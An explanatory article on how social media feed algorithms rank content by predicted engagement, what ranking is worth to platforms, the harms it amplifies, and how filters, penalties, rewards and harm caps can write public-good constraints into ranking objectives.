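# Public-good constraints in recommender objectives: how they work, and whether firms can reduce harm and keep their profit

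## What does a feed algorithm maximise, and how does that earn money?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts or videos, for each user. Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn and X (formerly Twitter) all run one. On Facebook and Instagram, software now picks most of the content. According to *The Missing Link* (2026), only 17% of the content on Facebook and 7% on Instagram comes from accounts the user has chosen to follow.

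Most feed algorithms rank items largely by predicted engagement, which means user actions such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and spending time watching. Higher engagement tends to go with more use of the platform, which sells users' attention to advertisers. Critics argue that ranking by engagement also spreads abuse, falsehood and political hostility. With a public-good constraint, the firm tries to address this by writing a social aim, such as less toxic content, into the formula or rules that order the feed. Whether it can do so and keep its profit depends on how the existing formula brings in money, and how much.

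### One request to a feed

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a current feed that serves 1.2 billion members. When a member opens LinkedIn, software gathers candidate posts from several sources, some by people in the member's network and some by strangers, and passes hundreds of them to a ranking model. For each post, the model estimates how likely the member is to take each of several actions. These include "long dwell", which means staying on the post beyond a time threshold that varies with the type of post, and "contribution", which means a like, comment or share. The system combines each post's estimates into a weighted sum, ranks the posts by that score, and then adjusts the list using "business logic". It must do all this within a few hundred milliseconds, tens of thousands of times a second.

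The estimates come mostly from past behaviour. LinkedIn's model takes in up to 1,000 of a member's recent post views, each paired with what the member did, and predicts how the member would respond to new candidate posts. This let the engineers drop about 80% of the signals that the previous model used, but they had to keep popularity, because one member's history does not show how other people are reacting to a new post. This fits the economist Tom Cunningham's general account in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), where he lists how often this user engaged with similar items and how often other users engaged with this one as two predictors that often matter most.

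In symbols, the score of item $i$ for user $u$ is

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_k w_k\,\hat p_k(u,i)$$

where $\hat p_k(u,i)$ is the predicted probability that the user takes action $k$ on the item, and $w_k$ is the weight the firm puts on that action. This is the ranking objective, the formula whose value the system tries to make as large as possible when it orders a feed. The model estimates the probabilities. People at the firm decide what the weights should be, and the weights can matter as much as the predictions. In code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, as Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) note in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. Take a like as worth 1 and a reply as worth 27. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.054 = 0.154.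 A post with a 2% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply scores 0.02 + 0.27 = 0.29. The second post goes on top, although the user is five times less likely to like it.

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a day-long workshop whose 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms. It describes the weighted sum as the core of a typical feed algorithm, but the full algorithm often contains hundreds of further terms and adjustments. Some of these score an item's quality regardless of who is viewing it, for instance by marking down spam. "Ranks by engagement" is therefore shorthand for "ranks mostly by engagement", and the extra terms complicate several of the experiments below.

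### From engagement to advertising revenue

A like earns nothing by itself. For a feed that lives on advertising, revenue is roughly

$$\text{daily users}\times\text{minutes per user}\times\text{ads per minute}\times\text{price per ad}$$

Ranking works mainly on the first two terms. The first is close to what the industry calls retention: whether users keep coming back, often measured by daily active users. (Ranking can also touch the last term, because advertisers object to some of the content that a feed might place next to their ads.)

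According to Cunningham, executives care most about long-run retention and would give up a good deal of engagement to increase it. Most publicly listed platforms report just one non-financial figure in their quarterly results, the number of active users, and Cunningham knew of none that reported total engagement.

Firms rank posts by engagement mainly because software can predict it for a single post. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025) points out that a goal like keeping users entertained does not settle which post to show to whom right now. Firms also cannot directly observe how much one post contributed to a person's return next month; they can only infer it from experiments. They can, however, log clicks and likes immediately and in enormous numbers, so they use engagement as a stand-in, which works on the whole.

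Maximising clicks does not always maximise retention. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to maximise a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run. The workshop participants similarly concluded from their own platforms that long or effortful actions, such as writing a longer comment or bookmarking an item, tend to matter more for retention than quick ones. It is hard to measure how much more. Testing many sets of weights would take many large, long experiments. Estimates from ordinary usage data are more precise, but they mix the effect of the content with differences between the people who saw it. Firms therefore do not really know which weights would maximise retention, so it is possible that a less harmful feed would also earn more.

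### Four things a firm might be maximising

Disputes about what platforms "maximise" often run together goals that sit at different heights in the organisation. Cunningham and colleagues separate four.

| Level | What it is | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline objective") | Totals that a team or the whole company tries to move | Daily active users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking content |
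| Team goal ("holdback objective") | Gains over 6–12 months, compared with users who did not get the new features | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality |
| Launch test ("launch objective") | Results of a 1–2 week experiment that inform whether a change goes live | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
| Ranking formula ("value function objective") | Predictions that the software combines for each item | Predicted click, predicted quality |

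LinkedIn's paper covers the bottom two rows. Its formula combines predictions of long dwell, contribution and other actions, and the company's engineers judge a new model by time spent and by the number of likes, comments and reshares. An executive who denies that the company maximises engagement and a critic who insists that it does can both be right if the executive is talking about the top row and the critic about the bottom one.

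The levels also affect whether a constraint survives. A harm penalty, a term that subtracts from an item's score in proportion to its predicted harm, belongs in the bottom row of the table. But a change to the formula must pass the launch test before it reaches the public. If the people running that test look only at clicks and impressions, a penalty that works as intended may register as a loss, and the team will drop it. Every row includes some measure of quality, so firms evidently have ways to track it, but that doesn't show how much weight they give it.

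### Tests and holdouts

In a launch test, the firm randomly assigns some users to the new version and others to the old one, then compares averages. Because the assignment is random, a difference larger than random noise must come from the change. In tests of this kind, LinkedIn's new ranking model raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. Engineers on mature platforms consider a 2% gain in time spent large enough to publish, so a harm penalty that reduced time spent by 2% would cancel nearly all of the gain from a new ranking model.

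A holdout is a slower test in which the firm keeps a random group of users on an old or reduced version of the system to measure long-run effects. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls for holdouts of 12 months or more, with independent audits and public, aggregated results. One reason for the length is that a normal launch test can end before the full effect of a change appears. In an internal Facebook experiment from 2018, users whom Facebook moved to a nearly chronological feed spent 3% less time there after ten days, and their time was still falling when the experiment stopped.

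Even a long holdout is seriously limited as a way to study harm, because it compares viewers and not the people who write the posts. Those writers still post for an audience that mostly has the ranked feed, so if ranking rewards outrage, users in both groups see posts by people who have learned to be outrageous. The long-running experiments that platforms described at the workshop did not measure anything about the people who write posts.

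### What ranking is worth

A platform can measure what engagement ranking is worth by turning it off and showing the newest posts first. Several platforms have done this for a random share of their users.

The best-known case dates from the 2020 US election, when academics working with Meta moved consenting users of Facebook and Instagram to near-chronological feeds. Over three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, a summary from the University of Texas at Austin, reports that participants who kept the ranked feed spent 73% more time per day than the average US monthly user, while those on the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological group therefore spent about 21% less time than the ranked group, which matches the Facebook figure. These numbers also show that the volunteers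 were heavy users to begin with, and lighter users might react differently.

Twitter kept about 1% of its users on a chronological timeline after it introduced ranking in 2016. Years later, those users were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Across the experiments that Cunningham surveyed in 2023, engagement ranking typically raised time spent by 10% to 99%, but daily active users by only 1% to 9%. Without ranking, most people still visit, but they leave sooner and so see fewer ads.

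These numbers are old, and the newest comparable experiment does not replace them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised a composite measure of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how much people differ from one another). Switching the other way lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, a drop that could be due to chance. The team worked without X's cooperation and relied on participants' own reports of how much they used the platform, so the study gives no figure for minutes or revenue. People kept following accounts they had found through the ranked feed, which suggests that the effect of switching the algorithm off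 may understate what it had already contributed. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, and Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out that the effects differed because the groups were made up of different kinds of people.

The 20% gap does not measure what a firm would lose by adding a public-good constraint to its ranking formula. The chronological feeds in these tests usually kept some quality filters and diversity rules, and the ranked feeds contained many terms besides engagement, so the gap does not isolate the value of engagement prediction. More importantly, a harm penalty keeps personalisation, because it moves some posts down while the model still chooses the rest. The tests do show that firms depend heavily on ranking as a whole, which explains why they are wary of changing it.

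Chronological feeds are not harmless either. The abstract of the 2020 Meta study, as reproduced in the Institute for Data, Democracy & Politics' *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), reports that turning ranking off increased political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, though it reduced uncivil content on Facebook. Untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, presumably in part because the ranked feeds had been demoting it (moving it down without removing it). On Twitter, whether the ranked feed was more harmful depends on whether one counts the rate of borderline abuse or the total amount. *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023) found that the rate was about 8% higher in the chronological group, but that group saw 38% fewer posts, which comes to roughly a third less abuse per day.

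### Harm the firm does not pay for

Some harm costs the firm money. Low-quality content such as clickbait disappoints the people who click on it, and they gradually leave. Sensitive content such as abuse or hyperpartisan politics may do damage and still hold attention, so the firm's interests can conflict with the public's. If a post makes its readers despise some group, some of the harm falls on members of that group, even those who have never opened the app. Economists call this an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people other than the firm and its customers, and the revenue formula above does not include it.

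Users who dislike what the feed shows but keep coming back are an awkward case in between. The firm's accounts do not record the harm to them, but whether it counts as an externality depends on whether users are customers or only the audience that advertisers pay for.

Epstein and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch on X in a paper published in *PNAS* in August 2026. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 US users, asked them about their personal values, and had them install a browser extension that collected both their ranked "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed. A language model labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and conformity to rules. The researchers then estimated which values made the ranking more likely to boost a post from a followed account, and compared these with the values each user said they cared about. They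 measured the match with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other.

Posts from followed accounts matched users' own values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30. But the content the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with users' values, at −0.15 overall, −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans.

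Their explanation depends on the weights. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but replies had almost no correlation with values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans), perhaps because people often reply in order to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement events, but a heavy weight on them could let a few angry replies fill a feed with provocative posts, which would then draw more angry replies. This is plausible, but the authors say clearly that they have not tested it causally. The evidence about replies is also thin, because the data contained only 961 labelled engagement events from 149 people, about 65 of them replies.

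The best support comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). Bier said that X no longer favours replies as it once did, and called the reply predictor the largest contributor to "ragebait" (posts that bait people into anger). The month before, X had multiplied the predictor's influence by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier said cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If that is accurate, changing one weight greatly reduced ragebait, but in the quoted remarks Bier does not say how the change affected usage.

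An earlier audit comes closer to measuring harm to other people. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) studied 806 US Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets of the ranked timeline and the ten newest tweets from followed accounts, shuffled the two sets together, and asked the same questions about every tweet. Because both sets came from the same person at the same moment, differences between them reflect the ranking and not the person's choice of whom to follow.

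The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones (by 0.47 SD), and the political ones expressed more hostility towards the side the author opposed (0.24 SD). In an earlier version of the paper, 62% of the ranked political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52% of the chronological ones, and 46% attacked the other side, compared with 38%. After reading the ranked tweets, readers felt worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD) and a little better about their own side (0.08 SD). When asked whether they would like to see more such tweets, they rated the ranked tweets barely higher overall (0.06 SD) and the ranked political tweets lower (0.18 SD).

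These are reactions to single tweets, from a sample that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users at large. It is unclear whether they add up to lasting hostility. The 2020 Meta study found no effect on affective polarisation (dislike of the other party and its supporters), and neither did Gauthier and colleagues on X. Gauthier and colleagues did find that people who switched to the ranked feed shifted 0.12 SD towards conservative positions on policy and current news, with no comparable shift among people who switched it off. Effects on political opinion, in either direction, reach people who never use the platform, and they don't change what advertisers pay.

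One possible remedy is to show people what they say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the twenty or so tweets that each participant had rated and rebuilding a timeline from the ten that the participant most wanted to see. The rebuilt timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's version. But almost all of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents stayed about as common as before.

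That is what one would expect of an externality, and it suggests that serving individual users better will not remove the harm to everyone else, so the ranking has to account for that harm directly. Milli and colleagues also tried a very mild way of doing this. When a user's ratings left tweets tied, they put the less hostile tweet first. This greatly reduced hostile content without crowding out tweets from the other side. However, they ranked only twenty tweets per person, half of them selected by Twitter's engagement ranking. Nobody scrolled through the result as a live feed, so its effect on time spent is unknown.

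## How can a public aim be written into a ranking objective?

If a firm wants harm to affect ranking beyond breaking ties between posts, it can use a filter, a demotion multiplier, a harm penalty, a reward for wanted content, a harm cap or a cap on personalisation. These methods guarantee quite different things, as a small example shows.

Suppose a feed has room for two of four candidate posts. Each post's value is its score under the ordinary ranking formula, which represents the engagement or revenue the firm expects from it. Its harm is a predicted score between 0 and 1, such as the probability that readers would find it abusive.

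| Post | Value | Predicted harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.8 |
| B | 9 | 0.1 |
| C | 7 | 0.5 |
| D | 6 | 0 |

This example assumes that values and harms add up across posts and that the order of the posts doesn't matter. The ordinary feed shows A and B, with a total value of 19 and a total harm of 0.9.

### Filters and demotion multipliers

A filter removes every item whose predicted harm $h_i$ is above a threshold $\tau$:

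$$\text{show item } i \text{ only if } h_i\le\tau$$

With a threshold of 0.7, the filter removes A, and the feed shows B and C (value 16, harm 0.6). The filter guarantees that no item above the threshold appears, however much engagement it would bring. It doesn't limit the feed's total harm, so a feed of twenty posts with a harm of 0.5 each would pass. Like every guarantee in this section, this one applies to predicted harm, so its reliability depends on how accurate the predictions are.

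X runs a filter of this kind after its ranking model. The company published its working ranking weights and filtering code on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) on the Russian news site SecurityLab. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog walk-through of the code, describes a separate visibility system that can allow a post, cover it with a warning users can tap through, or drop it. The ranker selects 50 posts for a feed of 35 because the visibility system will drop some of them. Following an author switches off 26 of the checks. X tunes some of its spam classifiers to catch as much as possible, so they also catch innocent posts, which is easier to accept when the post comes from a stranger. One filter exists only to comply with Brazilian law during the 2026 elections. X has also released a tool that shows people which labels on their posts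 or accounts might limit their visibility, according to Social Media Today.

A threshold's effect depends heavily on who sets it. Meta's systems blocked advertisements only when they rated the chance of fraud at 95% or higher, according to internal documents described in the OECD's *Meta's AI Ad Systems Enable Widespread Scam and Illegal Ads* (2025). An advertisement rated 90% likely to be a scam would therefore have run. The OECD puts revenue from scam and illegal advertisements at up to 10% of Meta's annual total, which gives the company a reason to keep the threshold high.

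A demotion multiplier leaves the item in the running but shrinks its score:

$$\text{score}_i=m_i v_i,\qquad 0<m_i<1$$

Halving the scores of A and C lowers A to 5, below D's 6, so the feed shows B and D. A multiplier of 0.75 lowers A only to 7.5, so A stays in the feed. A multiplier therefore does not guarantee any particular level of harm. With a multiplier of $m$, a demoted post needs $1/m$ times as much value to keep its place, and a sufficiently engaging post will have that much.

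X uses multipliers for aims other than reducing harm. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75, so such a post needs a third more predicted value to rank equally with one from a followed account. When several posts by one author are being ranked, the second keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, with a floor of 25%. A multiplier meant to lower scores would raise a negative one, since halving −2 gives −1. X's code avoids this by first converting all negative scores to values just above zero.

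### Penalties and rewards

With a harm penalty, an item's score becomes

$$\text{score}_i=v_i-\lambda h_i$$

The harm weight, $\lambda$, is how much value the system gives up to avoid one unit of predicted harm. Here is what happens to the four posts as $\lambda$ rises.

| Post | Score at λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6.8 | 5.2 |
| B | 9 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| C | 7 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| D | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
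| **Feed** | A and B | A and B | B and D |

Replacing A with D lowers the feed's value by 4 units and its harm by 0.8 units, a loss of 5 units of value per unit of harm avoided. The system therefore makes the swap when $\lambda$ exceeds 5, which gives the feed a value of 15 and a harm of 0.1.

A penalty guarantees this rate of exchange, but the level of harm can still change. If A's value rose to 12 in a heated news week, its score at $\lambda=6$ would be 7.2, A would return to the feed, and harm would rise back to 0.9.

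X's formula already contains penalties, such as a weight of −234 on a predicted report, compared with 0.5 on a predicted like. Twitter's earlier published formula also put a high weight on predicted negative feedback, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out. According to JOPR, X's weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, and the formula does not count reports that other people have already made. Some readers of X's code were therefore wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. A 0.1% chance of a report subtracts 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would barely change a post's score.

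These penalties mostly reflect the viewer's own displeasure. If a post abuses a group and its viewers enjoy that, few of them will report it and its score will drop only slightly, so $h_i$ has to measure harm to people other than the viewer separately.

A penalty can also turn out to do nothing at all. Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, model a platform that filters perfectly, so that users meet harmful items only elsewhere. A user who ignores the recommendations picks something from the wider internet, and a share $q$ of such picks is harmful. The platform maximises the probability of a click minus $\lambda$ times the probability of harm:

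$$p_{\text{click}}-\lambda\,(1-p_{\text{click}})\,q=(1+\lambda q)\,p_{\text{click}}-\lambda q$$

For any $\lambda$, this is largest when $p_{\text{click}}$ is largest. The platform can therefore add a harm penalty of any size and still end up with the same feed. The result holds only if recommendations don't change people's tastes, an assumption Chee and colleagues later drop. But the result shows that a penalty changes a feed only when some other available feed is less harmful and less engaging.

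A reward adds to the score of content that the firm or the public wants more of:

$$\text{score}_i=v_i+\beta g_i$$

where $g_i$ measures how much of the wanted quality the item has and $\beta$ is the weight on it. Suppose D is the only post with that quality, and $g_D=1$. Once $\beta$ exceeds 3, D overtakes B, and the feed shows A and D. Its harm is 0.8, barely lower than before, because the reward pushed out the lowest-scoring post in the feed, which happened to be nearly harmless. Raising $\beta$ further changes nothing. A reward can get more of the wanted content into the feed, but it doesn't control what leaves. The exception is a reward for harmlessness itself, $\beta(1-h_i)$, which is just a harm penalty in another form: every item gains the same $\beta$ and then loses $\beta h_i$.

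X's boost for friends, which Nikita Bier credited with cutting ragebait, is a reward. The published code adds 15 to a base reply weight of 5 for original posts by the user's mutual follows. If this is the change Bier described as multiplying the predictor's influence by 15, the increase is fourfold, from 5 to 20.

*First, do no harm* (2026) combines a penalty with a reward, in a proposal called RankAid for users at risk of suicide:

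$$\text{score}=\max\bigl(0,\ \text{relevance}-\alpha\, s\cdot\text{risk}+\beta\, s\cdot\text{help}\bigr)$$

Here $s$ is the user's estimated vulnerability, from 0 (stable) to 1 (extreme crisis), and "help" is the item's potential to calm the person. Suppose $\alpha=\beta=1$, a dangerous post has relevance 0.9 and risk 0.8, and a calming post has relevance 0.4 and help 0.6. For a stable user, the scores are the same as the relevance values, 0.9 and 0.4. For a user in extreme crisis, they are 0.1 and 1.0. The penalty lowers the dangerous post's score, and the reward makes a useful post more likely to replace it. Estimating $s$ is the hard part, and the proposal leaves it to outside methods such as analysing what the user writes.

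### Caps on harm and on personalisation

With a harm cap, the firm sets the permitted amount of harm and maximises value within it:

$$\max_{x}\ \sum_i x_i v_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i x_i h_i\le H$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if the feed shows item $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. The cap guarantees that total predicted harm stays at or below $H$, whatever happens to engagement.

In *Large scale multi-objective optimization*, Basu, Saha and Chatterjee (2016) describe a method they developed for LinkedIn that maximises expected clicks while keeping expected complaints, summed over all users, below a limit $R$. A platform could meet this limit even if a small group of users saw nearly all the objectionable posts. The method therefore also allows narrower limits, such as one on complaints from English-speaking users or one on the number of messages any single user receives.

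Caps and penalties can work together. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese video platform Bilibili that allows at most two advertisements per list, with a minimum distance between them. The system discards any list that breaks these rules, then scores the rest by revenue plus engagement, minus a penalty for each advertisement. The aim is commercial, since too many advertisements annoy users, but the same mathematics would work for limiting abusive content.

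A cap on personalisation limits how far one user's feed can differ from everyone else's. Borgs, Chayes and colleagues (2023), in *Disincentivizing Polarization in Social Networks*, propose the rule

$$p_{u,c}\ \ge\ \gamma\,\bar p_c$$

where $p_{u,c}$ is the share of user $u$'s feed that comes from category $c$, $\bar p_c$ is the average share across all users, and $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0$ the firm may personalise as it likes, and at $\gamma=1$ everyone gets the same mix. The rule guarantees that if some users see a category, every user sees at least a little of it. If nobody wants a category, nobody has to see it.

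Borgs and colleagues adopted this rule after finding a problem with a simpler one, which barred any user's mix from differing from the average by more than a fixed amount, $\Delta$. Suppose 70% of users like only left-leaning posts and 30% like only right-leaning ones. With $\Delta=0.35$, the most profitable solution gives the majority only left-leaning posts and makes half of the minority's feed left-leaning too. The average is already close to the majority's taste, so moving the minority loses the least profit. Under the revised rule with $\gamma=0.5$, both groups give up something, though the minority still gives up more. The majority's feed is 15% right-leaning and the minority's is 35% left-leaning.

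### The harm weight behind a cap

A cap and a penalty look like different instruments, but each cap has a matching harm weight. Suppose many users all have the same four candidate posts, and a cap limits harm to 0.6 on average across them. The firm can give some users A and B (harm 0.9) and others B and D (harm 0.1). It wants as many as possible on A and B, and the cap allows 62.5%:

$$0.625\times0.9+0.375\times0.1=0.6$$

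$$0.625\times19+0.375\times15=17.5$$

To check that no other arrangement does better, replace the ban on exceeding the limit with a charge. Each feed pays $\lambda$ for every unit of harm above 0.6 and earns $\lambda$ for every unit below:

$$L=V-\lambda\,(H_{\text{feed}}-0.6)$$

where $V$ is the feed's value and $H_{\text{feed}}$ its harm. Mathematicians call this expression a Lagrangian. An arrangement that obeys the cap on average never pays a net charge, so its average value can't be higher than the best $L$ available. That makes the best $L$ a ceiling on what the firm can earn under the cap, whichever $\lambda$ one tries. At $\lambda=3$ the best feed is A and B, and the ceiling is 18.1. At $\lambda=8$ it is B and D, and the ceiling is 19. At $\lambda=5$ the two feeds tie, and the ceiling reaches its lowest point, 17.5. The arrangement above earns exactly that, so it must be the best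 possible.

Lagrangian duality links the best value achievable under a harm cap to the lowest upper bound on that value from penalizing harm at a rate $\lambda$. The $\lambda$ that gives the lowest bound is the value lost per unit of harm avoided at the margin. For example, if tightening the cap from 0.6 to 0.5 lowers the best average value from 17.5 to 17, the loss is 5 units of value per unit of harm avoided.

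If the cap were 1.0, the ordinary feed would already comply and the matching weight would be zero. *Personal-Agent Mediated Recommendation with Cross-Platform User History* (2026) derives the same pattern for a minimum standard of recommendation quality. Either the system already meets the minimum and the weight is zero, or quality is exactly at the minimum.

Engineers can set either a limit on harm or the weight of a harm penalty, whichever number they find easier to defend. In the method that Basu and colleagues describe, engineers set the limits and the software learns the weights. The software then ranks items in the feed by an engagement score minus a harm penalty, which is a weight times the probability of a complaint. Each extra limit adds its own weight. Software can find a weight by raising it while the limit is broken and lowering it afterwards, as *LWGR* (2026) does when training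 a recommender.

A fixed weight and a cap still behave differently when circumstances change. In the heated week when A is worth 12, a firm with a fixed $\lambda$ of 6 lets harm rise to 0.9. A firm with an average cap of 0.6 keeps harm where it was, and the weight needed to match that cap rises from 5 to 7.5. Similarly, a pollution tax fixes the price of polluting, while a quota fixes the amount.

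### Where penalties and caps part

If the cap of 0.6 applies to each feed individually, the best feed that complies is B and C, with a value of 16. No harm weight produces this feed, because C would have to outscore both D, which requires $\lambda$ below 2, and A, which requires $\lambda$ above 10.

The chart shows all six possible feeds. M is the mixture in which 62.5% of users get A and B, and the dots are other mixtures of the same two feeds.

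```
value
19.0 |                                    AB
18.5 |                                .
18.0 |                            .
17.5 |                        M
17.0 |                    .                               AC
16.5 |                .
16.0 |            .           BC      AD
15.5 |        .
15.0 |    BD
14.5 |
14.0 |
13.5 |
13.0 |                    CD
     +--------------------------------------------------------
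      0       0.2     0.4     0.6     0.8     1.0     1.2  harm
```

The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes from which the firm cannot cut harm without losing value. If every user must get the same feed, the frontier consists of BD, BC and AB. The other three feeds are not on it. AD, for example, has the same value as BC but more harm. If the firm may mix feeds across users, the frontier is the straight line from BD to AB, and its slope is the harm weight, 5. BC is then no longer on the frontier, because M has the same harm and 1.5 more value.

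Devanur and Gopi (2024), in *Ranking with Multiple Objectives*, write that a weighted sum of two objectives can trace out the entire Pareto frontier. In the example, this holds for the line but not for the three points. They also prove that, once mixing is allowed, the best solution to their problem is either one ranking or a mixture of two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring items. The example is consistent with this result, since at $\lambda=5$ B comes first, A and D tie for second, and C is last. The weight alone doesn't settle the tie, so the firm also needs to know how often to put A ahead of D.

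The mixture adds 1.5 units of value, but it gives 62.5% of users a feed with a harm of 0.9, which is 50% above the cap of 0.6. A firm could truthfully report that its average harm meets the cap while most of its users are over it. Devanur and Gopi saw a related problem in data from LinkedIn's feed. Adding up two objectives with the same weights for every request left some feeds very good on one objective and poor on the other. They got more even results by maximising the product of the two totals for each feed, because a product is small whenever either factor is small.

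A penalty can make the ranking select B and C if it applies only to harm above the limit, for example by subtracting nothing from feeds with a harm of 0.6 or less and more than 10 units of value for each unit of harm above that. Borgs and colleagues describe a similar version of their personalisation rule, which charges a platform only for falling short of the required share. When they tested it on the film ratings of 58 people, a platform facing a low charge paid it and kept personalising, while a high enough charge made it obey the rule. The drawback of this kind of penalty is that the software has to score whole feeds, because whether C is acceptable depends on what else the feed contains.

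The gap between BC and the line is large here because the feed has only two slots. In a feed of fifty posts, swapping one changes the totals only slightly, so a penalty can usually produce nearly the same result as a cap on each feed.

### Choosing a form

Filters suit illegal content because a post is either legal or not, and no amount of engagement makes up for showing an illegal one. With a penalty or a multiplier, a sufficiently popular illegal post would still get through.

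Much harmful content is legal, though, and varies by degree. A filter would need an arbitrary cutoff between sarcasm and contempt, whereas a penalty lowers the score of a mildly hostile post a little and that of a vicious one a lot. A penalty also reduces harm with the least loss of value, since the first posts it displaces are those that do the most damage relative to the value they add over their replacements. Multipliers are cruder, but they work when a classifier gives only a yes-or-no label and the firm doesn't trust it enough to remove anything. Rewards make sense when the aim is more of something, such as reliable news, but they must be combined with a penalty if harm is also supposed to fall.

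A regulator would struggle to enforce a harm weight. Suppose the law required $\lambda=6$, which is enough to keep A out of the feed. The firm could double all its engagement weights, making A worth 20 and D worth 12. The harm weight would still be 6, but A would score 15.2 and return to the feed. To notice this, an inspector would have to understand the whole formula and follow every change to it.

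A cap is easier to check because an inspector can compare what users saw with the limit and ignore the formula. Borgs and colleagues give a version of their rule for an auditor who has only a record of what each user was shown. The regulator still has to decide how to measure harm, whether the limit applies to each feed or to the average and, for a cap on personalisation, which categories count. Borgs and colleagues acknowledge that their rule treats a hate group's posts like those of any other minority, so a platform that adopted it would also need a filter or a penalty.

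## How is a constrained feed computed, and how is the weight on harm chosen?

A firm can apply a cap on each feed one user at a time. With a cap on total complaints across all users, whether one member may see a borderline post depends on what everyone else sees, so in principle the firm has to choose all the feeds at once. Basu and colleagues, whose LinkedIn method limits total complaints, timed their solver on problems of this kind. A problem with a million variables took 39 minutes on one machine, and they estimated that ten million variables would take about three days and a hundred million about a year. LinkedIn now has 1.2 billion members, so its full problem would be far larger.

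The firm has far less time than that. In an article for Columbia Business School, the marketing researcher Yegor Tkachenko explains that people get frustrated with delays longer than about 100 milliseconds. Sending data back and forth takes half of that, leaving about 50 milliseconds for computing. The firm also has to compute each feed before it knows who else will visit that day.

### Solving offline, scoring online

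The usual way out relies on the link between caps and harm weights. Let $x_{ui}$ be the probability of showing item $i$ to user $u$, $p_{ui}$ the predicted engagement, $r_{ui}$ the predicted probability of a complaint, and $R$ the limit on total complaints. If complaints carry a weight of $\mu$, the firm wants to maximise

$$\sum_u\Bigl[\sum_i x_{ui}\,(p_{ui}-\mu r_{ui})\Bigr]+\mu R$$

The last term stays the same whatever anyone sees, and each bracket involves only one user. Once the firm knows $\mu$, it can therefore build each feed separately by ranking posts on $p_{ui}-\mu r_{ui}$. The harm weight $\mu$, which engineers call a multiplier, is all the firm needs to know about other users when it builds one user's feed.

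The work then splits into two stages:

1. Offline, engineers take a random sample of recent visits and solve the full problem for that sample, which can take minutes or hours. They keep the multipliers and throw away the feeds.
2. Online, when a member arrives, the software predicts engagement and complaints for each candidate post, combines them using the stored multipliers, and sorts.

*Constrained Optimization for Homepage Relevance* (Agarwal, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) describes an early system of this kind at LinkedIn. The system filled a single homepage slot with one of several promotional boxes, such as an invitation to import an address book or endorse a contact's skills. It aimed to maximize clicks while giving each box a minimum number of views or clicks. The team drew 100 samples of 300 visits each, solved each one in 10–15 minutes, and averaged the multipliers. Samples of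 500 visits took up to 50 minutes and gave almost the same answer.

A multiplier can leave two items tied, as in the four-post example. LinkedIn's engineers handled this by adding a small penalty for departing from a reference plan, such as showing every box equally often. With that penalty, the multipliers determine an exact probability for each box, and the software picks one at random using those probabilities.

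In a live test in March 2014, the best version raised the click rate by 51%. The old system was easy to beat because it used hand-written priorities that were mostly the same for everyone. The new system also missed some of its limits. One box was supposed to get 7% of views but got 2.4%, and its clicks fell by 61%. The offline problem had left out some features of the real site, including a rule that temporarily stopped showing a box to members who had seen it too often, and boxes that sometimes had nothing to show. A firm that caps harm this way would also have to check the live feed, because a cap that holds in the offline calculation can fail there.

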